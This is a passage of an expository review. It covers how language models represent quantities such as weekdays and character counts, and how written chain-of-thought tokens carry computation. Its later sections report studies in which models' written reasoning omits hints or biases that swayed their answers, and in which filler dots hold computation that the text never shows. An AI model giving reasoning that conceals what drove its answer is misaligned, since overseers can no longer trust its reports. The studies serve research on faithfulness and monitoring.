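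Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that Llama-3.1-8B represents the weekdays as seven discrete states. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed activations at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues changed them at layer 2, so that many more layers could process the change. The outputs barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The activations in later layers also moved in steps, so the final softmax can't be the only cause of the steps. When they varied the distance from the centre as well as the angle, they found seven stable regions extending outwards like spokes.

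They also looked for something that the arcs between weekdays could represent. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day, but not on the weekday circle.

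This is strong evidence against a continuous weekday representation in this model. Both the content and the vehicle seem to consist of seven separate states, although the states keep their calendar order. The stable regions are weaker evidence than the clock times, because nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity marks a region that the model normally uses. Gupta and colleagues also point out that days of the week are unusually well suited to discrete representation, since there is no day between Monday and Tuesday.

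Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network on video of a car in a valley. This is a better example of continuous content because the car passes through every position on the slope. When they moved an activation in a straight line between those for two car positions, the predicted image showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car. When they moved it along the fitted curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. The activations and the positions they represent are both continuous here, apart from rounding.

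### Counting the characters in a line

In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but it receives tokens, not characters. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the line already has 42. With a space, "tin" brings the total to 46 and fits, while "aluminum" brings it to 51 and doesn't. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published online in 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

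Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along one straight direction. The researchers think a curve is a good compromise, because a separate direction for each count would use 150 dimensions and a single line wouldn't keep different counts distinct enough.

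The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. If both were numbers on a line, their dot product would be 42 × 50, which grows with the numbers and doesn't measure how far apart they are. On a circle of radius 1, the dot product of two points is the cosine of the angle between them, so it depends only on the difference. If each character is 2 degrees, the count is at 84 degrees and the width is at 100. An attention head that rotates the count by 16 degrees gets the maximum dot product, 1, when 8 characters remain. A head that rotates it by 40 degrees responds most when 20 remain, and with 8 remaining it gets cos(24°), or 0.91.

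These two values are close, so a single head gives only a rough estimate. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate one curve towards the other by different amounts. Together, these heads estimate the remaining space precisely. The real curves have more than two dimensions. The model then represents this space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

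Interventions support this account. Deleting the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The contents are discrete, since they are whole numbers, but the vehicle is much closer to continuous. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five, which suggests that the representations of neighbouring counts overlap rather than forming 150 separate clusters. In Maley's terms, this would be an analog representation whose resolution is coarser than the steps between the numbers it represents.

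### Probabilities as positions

A network might also represent how likely something is. Suppose a machine is permanently in one of two hidden states. It prints 1 with 80 percent probability in state A and 20 percent in state B. If both states are equally likely at first, the probability of A rises from 50 to 80 percent after the machine prints one 1, and to 94 percent after it prints a second. This probability can take many values between 0 and 1, even though there are only two states.

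With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about each state. If the machine also changes state at random, the possible beliefs may form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Engels and colleagues report that Shai and colleagues (2024) predicted such a pattern for a transformer trained on sequences from a machine with hidden states, and then found it in the transformer's activations. Points on a straight line between two beliefs are meaningful in this geometry. For example, the point halfway between certainty about A and certainty about B means that each is 50 percent likely. The content is a continuous quantity, and the vehicle (the activations) varies with it in very fine steps.

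That transformer learned from one artificial process, and Llama doesn't seem to represent uncertain weekdays in the same way. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how likely each day was. When the two days were equally likely, the activation stayed close to one day's spoke and moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. It would have been halfway between the two days if the weekday plane worked like the triangle. The model may still represent the two probabilities elsewhere in the activation.

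### Why training produces curves

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell et al., 2025), as summarised by Gupta and colleagues, develops a theory that relates the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept. Distances on the weekday circle illustrate how the two might match. Days that are one, two and three steps apart are 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 apart along the arc, in exact proportion to the number of days, but 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 apart in a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues found a similar contrast for people's ages in Llama. Distances between the model's outputs had a correlation of 0.999 with distances along the fitted curve, but only 0.36 with straight-line distances.

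One explanation for why training would produce a circle is that words for neighbouring months tend to appear in the same texts. Suppose the correlation between two months depends only on how many steps apart they are around the year, and falls with distance. The two strongest patterns in the table of correlations are then cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12), where k is the number of the month. Plotting each month by its values in these two patterns gives a circle, even though the calculation doesn't involve a network.

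In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each passage, and the months formed a circle in the raw data. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each record into 1,000 numbers, and its directions for the months also formed a circle.

In this explanation, overlap between directions can make readings more accurate, whereas the usual view of superposition treats overlap only as a source of error. Suppose the directions for "December" and "Christmas" each have a squared length of 0.6 and a dot product of 0.4. When both words are present, each gets a reading of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is correct. When only "December" is present, "Christmas" gets a false reading of 0.4, but this rarely matters if the words usually appear together. A rectifier with a negative constant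 can remove some of the remaining errors.

Whether a network arranges concepts in a circle also depends on how much it has to compress them. In a test with 12 artificial items with circular correlations, autoencoders with a rectifier arranged the items in a circle when they had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged the items in opposite pairs, and with twelve they gave each item its own direction, perpendicular to the others.

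These findings make a circle weaker evidence of how a model thinks. The circle may only reflect which words occur together, and it can form from twelve discrete items even if the points between them have no meaning.

### What a dictionary does to a curve

A sparse autoencoder can make a continuous curve look like a list of separate features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the autoencoder's dictionary can cover a curve. A small group of entries can together span the space containing the whole curve, with the same group used for every point, or entries can tile the curve, each responding to one stretch of it.

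A dictionary can reconstruct every point on the weekday circle by varying the strengths of four entries that point right, up, left and down. It can also use seven entries that point at the seven days, with two neighbours active for any point in between. This second dictionary would look much the same if every point on the circle were meaningful. So although the labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on fit its entries naturally, a researcher can't conclude from them alone that the model has seven separate concepts.

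The usual penalty on strengths also favours tiling. If n entries are evenly spaced around the circle, the point halfway between two neighbours needs a total strength of 1/cos(π/n):

| Entries on the circle | Total strength halfway between two entries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 1.01 |

Adding entries to the dictionary always lowers the penalty a little, so a larger dictionary can keep dividing the curve into smaller parts without reaching a natural stopping point.

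In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries mix the two methods, and they call this mixing dilution. Some entries respond to a narrow stretch of the curve and others to a broad one, many are redundant, and no compact group describes the whole curve. On artificial data made from known shapes, the dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active. With fewer, the shapes were split among unrelated entries, and with more, redundant entries became active.

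Dilution could explain several of the problems with dictionaries, including the differences between training runs. Strengthening one entry may push an activation off the curve instead of along it. An entry that makes little sense alone may have a clear role in a group. Grouping entries by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did, won't always recover the curve, so Bhalla and colleagues also look for entries that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

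The line-position curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a fairly clear example of tiling. Ten dictionary entries cover the counts from 1 to 150. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and combinations of two or three neighbours reconstruct the averages well. The dictionary entries and the curve are both valid descriptions of this model, but Gurnee and colleagues found the curve simpler for explaining how the model compares the count with the line width. However, they knew in advance which quantity to look for, which is much harder to know for concepts with no obvious scale.

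A discrete list of concepts can therefore come from the method used to analyze the network, and so can a continuous curve. The smooth weekday curve, for example, came from fitting a line through seven averages. Bhalla and colleagues are cautious about the word "manifold", which they call "partly convention" and "partly hope".

### Half a word

All these studies concern particular concepts. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) claim more generally that language models treat whole sentences as continuous in time and space.

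By time, they mean the position of tokens in a sequence. Normally every token counts once. Marro and colleagues gave each token s a duration d_s and multiplied its contribution to attention by that duration:

output = Σ d_s e^(score_s) v_s / Σ d_s e^(score_s)

When every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. Llama 3 8B was asked how many fruits were mentioned in a sentence that repeated "apple" four times. Shortening the four tokens' durations changed its most likely answer from 4 to 3, 2 and then 1. Across 200 similar tasks, the models gave 190 percent more distinct answers than they would have by always counting tokens. In another test, shortening "13" in "24 + 13" made the model treat "13" more like a single-digit number.

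Marro and colleagues consider these results incompatible with a discrete interpretation, but the formula makes the first one less surprising. Suppose each "apple" has a weight of 1 and the rest of the prompt has a weight of 4. Four apples at half duration receive 2/(2 + 4), or a third, of the attention, and so do two whole apples. Leaving aside information about position, attention produces the same output in both cases, so a model that counts using attention should answer "2" to both. The experiment is good evidence that a graded quantity affects the count. But the answers were still whole numbers, so it shows that the vehicle is continuous without showing that the content is.

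Marro and colleagues use "space" to mean the embedding vectors. A model can process a vector halfway between two tokens' embeddings even though no token has that vector, and they report that models give such vectors a meaning of their own. However, a network built from smooth functions produces some output for any vector, and ordinary text contains no half-length tokens or in-between embeddings. These experiments therefore show that the network can compute with intermediate values, but not that it uses them when it reads normal sentences. On that test, the weekday circle failed and the character count came much closer to passing.

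## How written tokens carry a computation forward

A model has to choose one whole token at every step, even though its vectors can vary finely. In gpt-oss-120b, that choice carries at most 17.6 bits, while the vector behind it takes up 46,080 bits, about 2,600 times as much. The model loses less than this ratio suggests when it writes a token, because the vector holds less information than its size in bits, and much of that information stays available afterward.

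### How much a token and a vector can hold

Both figures are upper limits. A token carries 17.6 bits only if all 201,088 possible tokens are equally likely. On average, a token carries −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of each possible token. In the toy example with "Paris" at 84.4 percent, "Lyon" at 11.4 percent and "banana" at 4.2 percent, that average is about 0.76 bits. At a temperature close to zero, a token carries almost no information, since anyone with the prompt and the weights could calculate which token comes next.

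The vector's figure of 46,080 bits is much further from the usable amount. With the weights fixed, the text determines the vector, so there can't be more distinct vectors than texts. There are 201,088⁵ possible five-token texts, which limits the vector to 88 bits. The text would need about 2,600 tokens for this limit to reach 46,080 bits. Even then, later layers might respond to only a few of the differences between vectors.

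### What later positions can read

A model retains more than the word it writes, because later positions can also attend to the key-value cache. Suppose the model draws "Paris" when "Lyon" had a probability of 11.4 percent. The text contains no trace of "Lyon", but the cached vectors at the preceding token, "is", may still contain the information that favoured it. Once the program has drawn the token, only the last layer's output has no further use, because it supplies no keys or values.

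If we deleted the cache and gave the same text to the same model, though, the model would compute the same keys and values again, apart from rounding, so the cache isn't a private memory. The keys and values can still contain results that a human reader wouldn't find in the text, because the reader doesn't run the text through the model's weights.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) formally defines a transformer in which every vector after the embedding depends only on vectors from the layer below. Attention at layer 31, for example, reads the vectors that earlier positions produced at layer 30. If a 36-layer model computes at layer 30 that the capital is Paris, the next position can use this result only in its last six layers. Adding more positions doesn't help, because each step from one position to another also moves up at least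 one layer, and the model has no layers after the 36th.

Writing the word "Paris" removes this obstacle. The program fetches the embedding of "Paris" and feeds it into layer 1, so all 36 layers can build on the result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

This is why a token can help even when it carries no new information. At a temperature of zero, "Paris" follows from text the model already had, but the model needed most of its layers to derive it. What it writes has to be a token, however, so a result that no token expresses can't return to the early layers intact. (Methods that feed back a vector in place of a word avoid this restriction.)

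### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer does much of its work in parallel because each layer processes all positions at once. It does much less in series, where each step depends on the result of the previous one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures serial work by circuit depth, the number of logic gates on the longest path from input to output.

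The standard theoretical limit on transformers without a chain of thought is a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and a gate can have any number of inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place these transformers inside TC⁰. The usual assumptions are that the number of layers is fixed and that numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length.

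TC⁰ includes adding up long lists of numbers. It probably doesn't include problems with long sequences of dependent steps, though nobody has proved this. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the limit changes with the number of tokens a transformer writes before answering an input of length n:

| Written steps | Steps if n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
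| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Slightly more at most, and still not whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Any problem that a finite automaton can solve |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time |

The step counts leave out constant factors. The limits on what a transformer can do rely on widely held but unproven conjectures, such as TC⁰ being smaller than the next class up, NC¹. The results showing what longer chains make possible assume a slightly idealised transformer, which spreads its attention equally over the positions with the top score, doesn't let any position attend to itself, and can normalise a chosen part of a vector in each layer instead of the whole.

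Li and colleagues get a similar result with a different model of rounding. If precision stays constant as the input grows, a single pass through a transformer can't determine whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. With T written steps, the transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing the output of one gate per token. Their construction allows a different set of weights for each input length, whereas real models use the same weights for every length.

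In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) apply the theory to two kinds of school mathematics problem, arithmetic expressions with brackets and systems of linear equations, using whole numbers modulo a prime. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the answers directly at all lengths, unless its width grows faster than any power of the length. But a five-layer transformer of fixed width can write out the solution to an arithmetic problem in ordinary notation, one operation at a time. When Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on these and two other tasks, accuracy without written steps was mostly below 60 percent.

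These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a large model solving any particular problem of ordinary size in one pass. They also show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. For large reasoning models, they support the conclusion that a long enough serial problem requires something like a written chain, but they don't establish which of the problems people ask about are long enough.

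### A chain of swaps

Suppose five cups stand in a row with the letters A to E under them, and someone swaps the contents of two cups at a time. A model that writes the arrangement after every swap needs only the last arrangement and the next instruction:

| Instruction | Written state |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap 1 and 5 | E C A D B |

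There are 120 possible arrangements, so a state contains at most 6.9 bits and would easily fit in one token if the vocabulary had a token for each. The written state contains everything about the past swaps that matters for the future ones. (The State over Tokens account treats chains of thought in general as stored states of this kind.)

The order of the instructions matters. Swapping positions 2 and 3 before positions 1 and 2 turns A B C D E into C A B D E instead of B C A D E, so a model can't find the answer just by counting how often each swap occurs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a fixed-depth transformer can't answer questions about such sequences at every length without writing intermediate tokens.

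But a network could handle more than one swap per layer by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining those pairs, and so on. This reduces 1,024 swaps to a single rearrangement in ten rounds, and it resembles the shortcuts that Klein thinks transformers learn. A deep model that had learned this method could handle quite long sequences in one pass.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a similar task, combining many rearrangements of five items. Without written states, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, no better than guessing a number from one to five. With written states, the models solved the task. The extra training targets that written states provide can't explain the whole improvement. Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the intermediate arrangements at earlier positions without feeding them back in as input, and those models did much worse.

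### How a small transformer uses its own text

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, looked inside transformers that had learned to write states. Their models had two layers with one attention head each. One task was running parity, where the state is 0 if the number of 1s so far is even and 1 if it is odd. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the complete text is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
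|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | end of input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the model has reached position 7 and has to write the token for position 8, it goes through these steps:

1. The first attention layer finds the end-of-input marker at position 5.
2. The first feed-forward block calculates which input comes next: 7 − 5 + 1 = 3.
3. The second attention layer attends to position 3 and copies its value, 1.
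4. The second feed-forward block combines this with the current token, also 1, and gets the new parity, 0.

Cabannes and colleagues call this circuit an iteration head. Its second-layer attention fetches the next piece of input. It doesn't have to fetch the last written state, because that state is the current token and is already in the residual stream. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes iteration heads more loosely as attending to what the model wrote earlier, such as "Step 4". Ordinary prose may require something like that, since a state can take several words and lie many tokens back.

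Interventions confirm the circuit's role. Accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers removed either head's attention to its target, but stayed perfect when they removed all the other attention instead. They also took a model that had learned only to copy its input and retrained just the second feed-forward block on parity, and it reached 100 percent accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the training data. The attention layers that take inputs in turn could therefore be reused for a new task, while the second feed-forward block held the rule for updating the state.

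Parity is a poor test of whether writing is necessary, since the order of the bits doesn't matter and a network can add them all up at once. Some of the small models in this study did better answering directly than writing out states, apparently because calculating positions was harder for them than summing as many as 32 bits.

Evidence from larger models is less complete. Pan and colleagues report that one group found early attention heads in Llama-2 that move information between related items in the part of a problem the model is working on. Another group found late feed-forward neurons that correspond to particular states in a state-tracking task. This mechanism kept working when the written steps were noisy or incomplete, so it can't have relied only on the last written state. A large model can also look back at the original question and run several methods in parallel, which the two-layer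 models had little capacity to do.

### Dots in place of words

If extra tokens help only because they give the model more computation, a row of dots might work as well as a chain of thought. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model has to decide whether any three vectors in a list of short digit vectors add up to a multiple of ten in every position. For the pairs 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to ten in both positions.

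A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters solved the hardest version perfectly when it produced dots before its answer, but not when it had to answer immediately, even after five times as many training steps. On a second puzzle, it reached 94 percent with dots. Pfau and colleagues propose a method in which the model adds one pair of inputs at each dot. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third input completes its sum, and the answer position then checks whether any dot found one. The extra positions are useful because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs, from 6 pairs for four inputs to 66 for twelve.

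None of those dots depends on the result of another, which is essential because the next token is always a dot, so writing it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Filler therefore adds parallel work but no serial depth, and any polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer inside TC⁰. Pan and colleagues interpret filler results as evidence that extra tokens provide computational depth regardless of what the tokens mean, but the theory of Pfau and colleagues contradicts this.

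The models also had difficulty learning to use filler. They needed training examples with written chains that split the problem into independent parts. When the chains had steps that depended on earlier results, as human reasoning often does, the models didn't learn to use filler. Earlier tests on Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no benefit from it.

That is no longer true of larger models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer, without training the models to use them:

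| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | A recalled fact plus a number | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | System of equations | 18% | 36% |
| Kimi K2.5, with its written reasoning turned off | System of equations | 31% | 46% |

Filler didn't help every model. A large Qwen 3 model improved slightly on a spelling task but not on addition. Filler placed before the question didn't help on these tasks, as we would expect in a network where no position can use information from later ones.

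Brauer and colleagues also tested whether the cached vectors at the dots matter. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died, and replaced the keys and values at 100 dots in one question's run with those from the other's. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The cached vectors at identical rows of dots can therefore hold different results, although the question and the weights determine both.

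With dots, the intermediate values of an equation problem appeared inside the model from lower to higher layers, in the same order as when it answered immediately, but spread over many positions. With a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The dots thus seem to stretch out a single pass, while the written solution splits the problem across several.

These results show that large models, including at least one trained to reason, can do useful computation while producing tokens that reveal nothing about it. But the tasks need only a few steps. The results give no reason to think that dots could replace a proof thousands of tokens long, and they don't show that the words in an ordinary chain of thought are merely filler.

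### Traces from the wrong maze

A chain could also consist of real words that have nothing to do with the problem. Valmeekam et al. (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch on puzzles with solutions that a program can check step by step. In one puzzle, the model has to find a path through a maze. The training text includes a trace of A* search, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance left. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (2025), each line of the trace records a square's coordinates, these two distances and which list the square joins.

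The researchers then trained other models on corrupted traces, in which the maze and its solution were correct but the steps between them were unrelated to that maze. These models solved about as many problems as those trained on correct traces, and did better on kinds of problems unlike their training data. Models trained on correct traces did better than those trained on solutions alone, but they sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. Further reinforcement learning on the answers raised accuracy without making the traces more valid, and the length of a trace was largely unrelated to how much computation the problem required.

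*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a related position paper, reports that accuracy stayed high when all the traces were correct or all were swapped, and fell only when the training data mixed the two. It suggests that models may benefit from a consistent pattern in the traces, whatever the traces mean.

The theory of serial computation limits this explanation, because a trace with no connection to the problem can't pass intermediate results from one step to the next and so can help no more than filler does. Either mazes of this size don't require a long serial computation, or the models used the traces in a way that the checking program doesn't detect. The experiments don't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare accuracy across training methods and don't test how changing a trace affects the answer. They also don't show that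 the models with *correct* traces ignored them.

The experiments show that learning to write reasoning can raise a model's accuracy even if the reasoning is nonsense. The rise alone is therefore no evidence that the steps mean what they appear to mean, though it is often treated as such. The result is much harder to extend to large reasoning models. Those models learn from huge amounts of text in which the words do relate to the subject, and they write their chains in ordinary language, which no simple program can verify. The position paper accepts that evaluating such chains may be "out of direct reach".

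### Longer and shorter versions of the same steps

Another way to separate the effect of meaning from that of length is to keep the steps the same and change only the wording. A terse chain might read "12 × 3 = 36", while a longer one reads "Each of the 12 boxes holds 3 pens, so there are 36 pens". If extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation, the model should do better with the longer version, whatever the added words say.

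*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) tests on eight benchmarks whether a longer chain of thought improves accuracy when its content stays the same. The researchers rewrote chains at different lengths and used a program and a language model to check that the facts, operations and intermediate values hadn't changed. The longer versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points when the language model did the checking, and by 5 to 10 when the program did it alone. Filler of the same length produced none of the gain.

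The ICML version of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* reports that 25 of 32 model-benchmark combinations favoured the longer chains under at least one of the two checks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because about 24 would do so by chance if length made no difference and the two checks were independent. The checks are probably correlated, which would lower the number expected by chance, but the size of the gains is still more informative than the count.

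The researchers also replaced every number in the chains with a placeholder, which roughly tripled the advantage of the longer versions on four arithmetic benchmarks. The pens example suggests a reason, since "# × # = #" doesn't show what to calculate, while "Each of the # boxes holds # pens" still describes the structure of the problem. In a separate test with quiz questions, naming a possible answer in the chain made the model at least 160,000 times more likely to give it, whether or not it was right. Extra words can therefore help or harm, depending on what they mention.

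Rewritten chains may look unnatural to a model, so the researchers also took chains that 25 models had produced themselves and compared short and long ones that followed the same plan. The extra tokens made almost no difference for models with their own reasoning training, but they did help smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's chains. On a set of school mathematics problems, they also helped models without reasoning training. The researchers examined the longer chains without knowing the outcomes and attributed these gains to extra checking.

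This study applies more directly to current systems than the maze experiments do because it includes reasoning models and natural language. Its finding that filler didn't help is consistent with the gains that Brauer and colleagues found. They added dots to questions that had no written reasoning, whereas this study compared filler with sentences about the problem. When a model has a usable written solution, more tokens apparently help little unless they add to its content.

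Chains can also help a model that didn't write them. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, gave weaker models the opening part of a stronger model's chain and let them continue. On competition mathematics, as little as the first 20 percent was enough for a weaker model to solve some problems it had previously failed. This also worked across model families, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The smaller model has different weights and never receives the larger one's cached vectors, so the help must have come from the text. The result doesn't show whether the larger model relied on the same passages to reach its own answer.

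## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model's chain of thought can help another model even if it didn't lead the first model to its own answer. A model that spells out "Paris" before answering that it has 5 letters may have needed the spelling to count them, or it might have given the same answer without it. To find out, researchers change the prompt or the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

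### Causing an answer and reporting its causes

These experiments measure two properties. One is whether the text causes the answer, so that different text would have led to a different answer. The other, called faithfulness, is whether the text reports what influenced the answer. But many studies of faithfulness test the first property, partly because if the text didn't affect the answer, the answer gives no reason to trust the text.

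Written reasoning can cause an answer even when it omits some of what influenced the model. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model exam questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They selected reasoning chains that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint, and pasted them after the same questions without the hint. The model then gave the hinted answer more often.

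Written reasoning can also read like a full explanation without causing the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a model that answered 96 percent of easy school science questions correctly, with or without a chain of thought. Removing some or all of the chain changed the model's answer less than 10 percent of the time.

Lanham and colleagues use the term *post-hoc* for reasoning that a model writes after its conclusion is settled. Probing early activations for the answer is another way to detect this. Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, just as a person can correctly explain a decision they have already made.

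### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

In an influential early test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased a prompt through its worked examples, for instance by making the same option correct in every one. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for those answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason are also influenced by hints that they don't mention in their written reasoning.

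Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe how this kind of test works:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks A.
2. The researchers ask again with a hint that points to another option, chosen at random. Suppose this is C.
3. If the model now picks C, they infer that it used the hint. They ignore all other cases.
4. A second language model judges whether the chain mentions the hint.

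The third step can go wrong because almost any change to a prompt can alter an answer, so some switches to C will be accidental. Macar and colleagues therefore asked each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. They counted a hint as effective only if it made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common.

Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models with three types of hint: a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80 percent of the chains that counted didn't mention the hint. With the metadata and black squares, almost none mentioned the hint.

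But Zaman and Srivastava argue that many of these chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text could list everything that affects a computation spread across a whole network. If so, a model that omits a hint once might mention it on another try. They drew 128 chains per question, kept the n chains that gave the hinted answer, and counted the c chains among them that mentioned the hint. They then calculated the probability that at least one of k chains would mention it:

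faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's hint, one model scored close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two stayed below 0.5. More attempts hardly raised the scores with the metadata or squares hints. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation as something worth acknowledging.

Faithful@16 shows whether a model can mention the hint, so a model can score about 0.9 even if it rarely does. If 4 of 40 chains mention the hint, the score is 0.88, but a reader, who usually sees only one chain, has a 90 percent chance of getting one that leaves the hint out.

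Zaman and Srivastava also replaced the chains that had failed the hint test with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. They conclude that other measures often classify the same chains as faithful. The results don't really conflict, because replacing the chains tests whether the text causes the answer, while the hint test checks whether the text reports an influence on it.

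An experiment by Macar and colleagues shows how a hint can affect the answer when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. For 40 questions, they gave the model the first sentence of a chain written with the hint, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish each one 100 times without the hint. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably have a similar effect, so this mainly shows that the text leads the model to the wrong answer. Better evidence that the hint affects the text is that the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning".

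This can also happen without a deliberate hint. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Such influences almost never appear in models' chains of thought, but the name affected which considerations the reasoning included, and some of these strongly affected the decision. For example, sentences describing the candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely.

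### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

Lanham and colleagues changed the chain of thought instead of the prompt. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The chains were typically about four sentences long. In one test, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

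In one example, the model's answer clearly depended on the text. The question says that 30 percent of people own a television and that 24 percent of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent. That was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67 percent.

This dependence varied greatly between tasks. The last two columns below give the average share of answers that changed across the possible places for a cut or a mistake:

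| Task | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Mixed exam questions (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, a chain of thought can change many answers without making them much more accurate, so the gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much a model relies on its written reasoning.

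Lanham and colleagues also had a language model reword the chains of thought, to test whether the original phrasing contained information that people couldn't see. Accuracy stayed almost the same, which suggests that the benefit came from the ordinary meaning of the text.

A model may depend on the text without following its argument, however. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, inserted finished chains into the prompt for 1,500 exam questions, some of them scrambled, and asked a model only for the answer:

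| Text in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chain | 49.9% |
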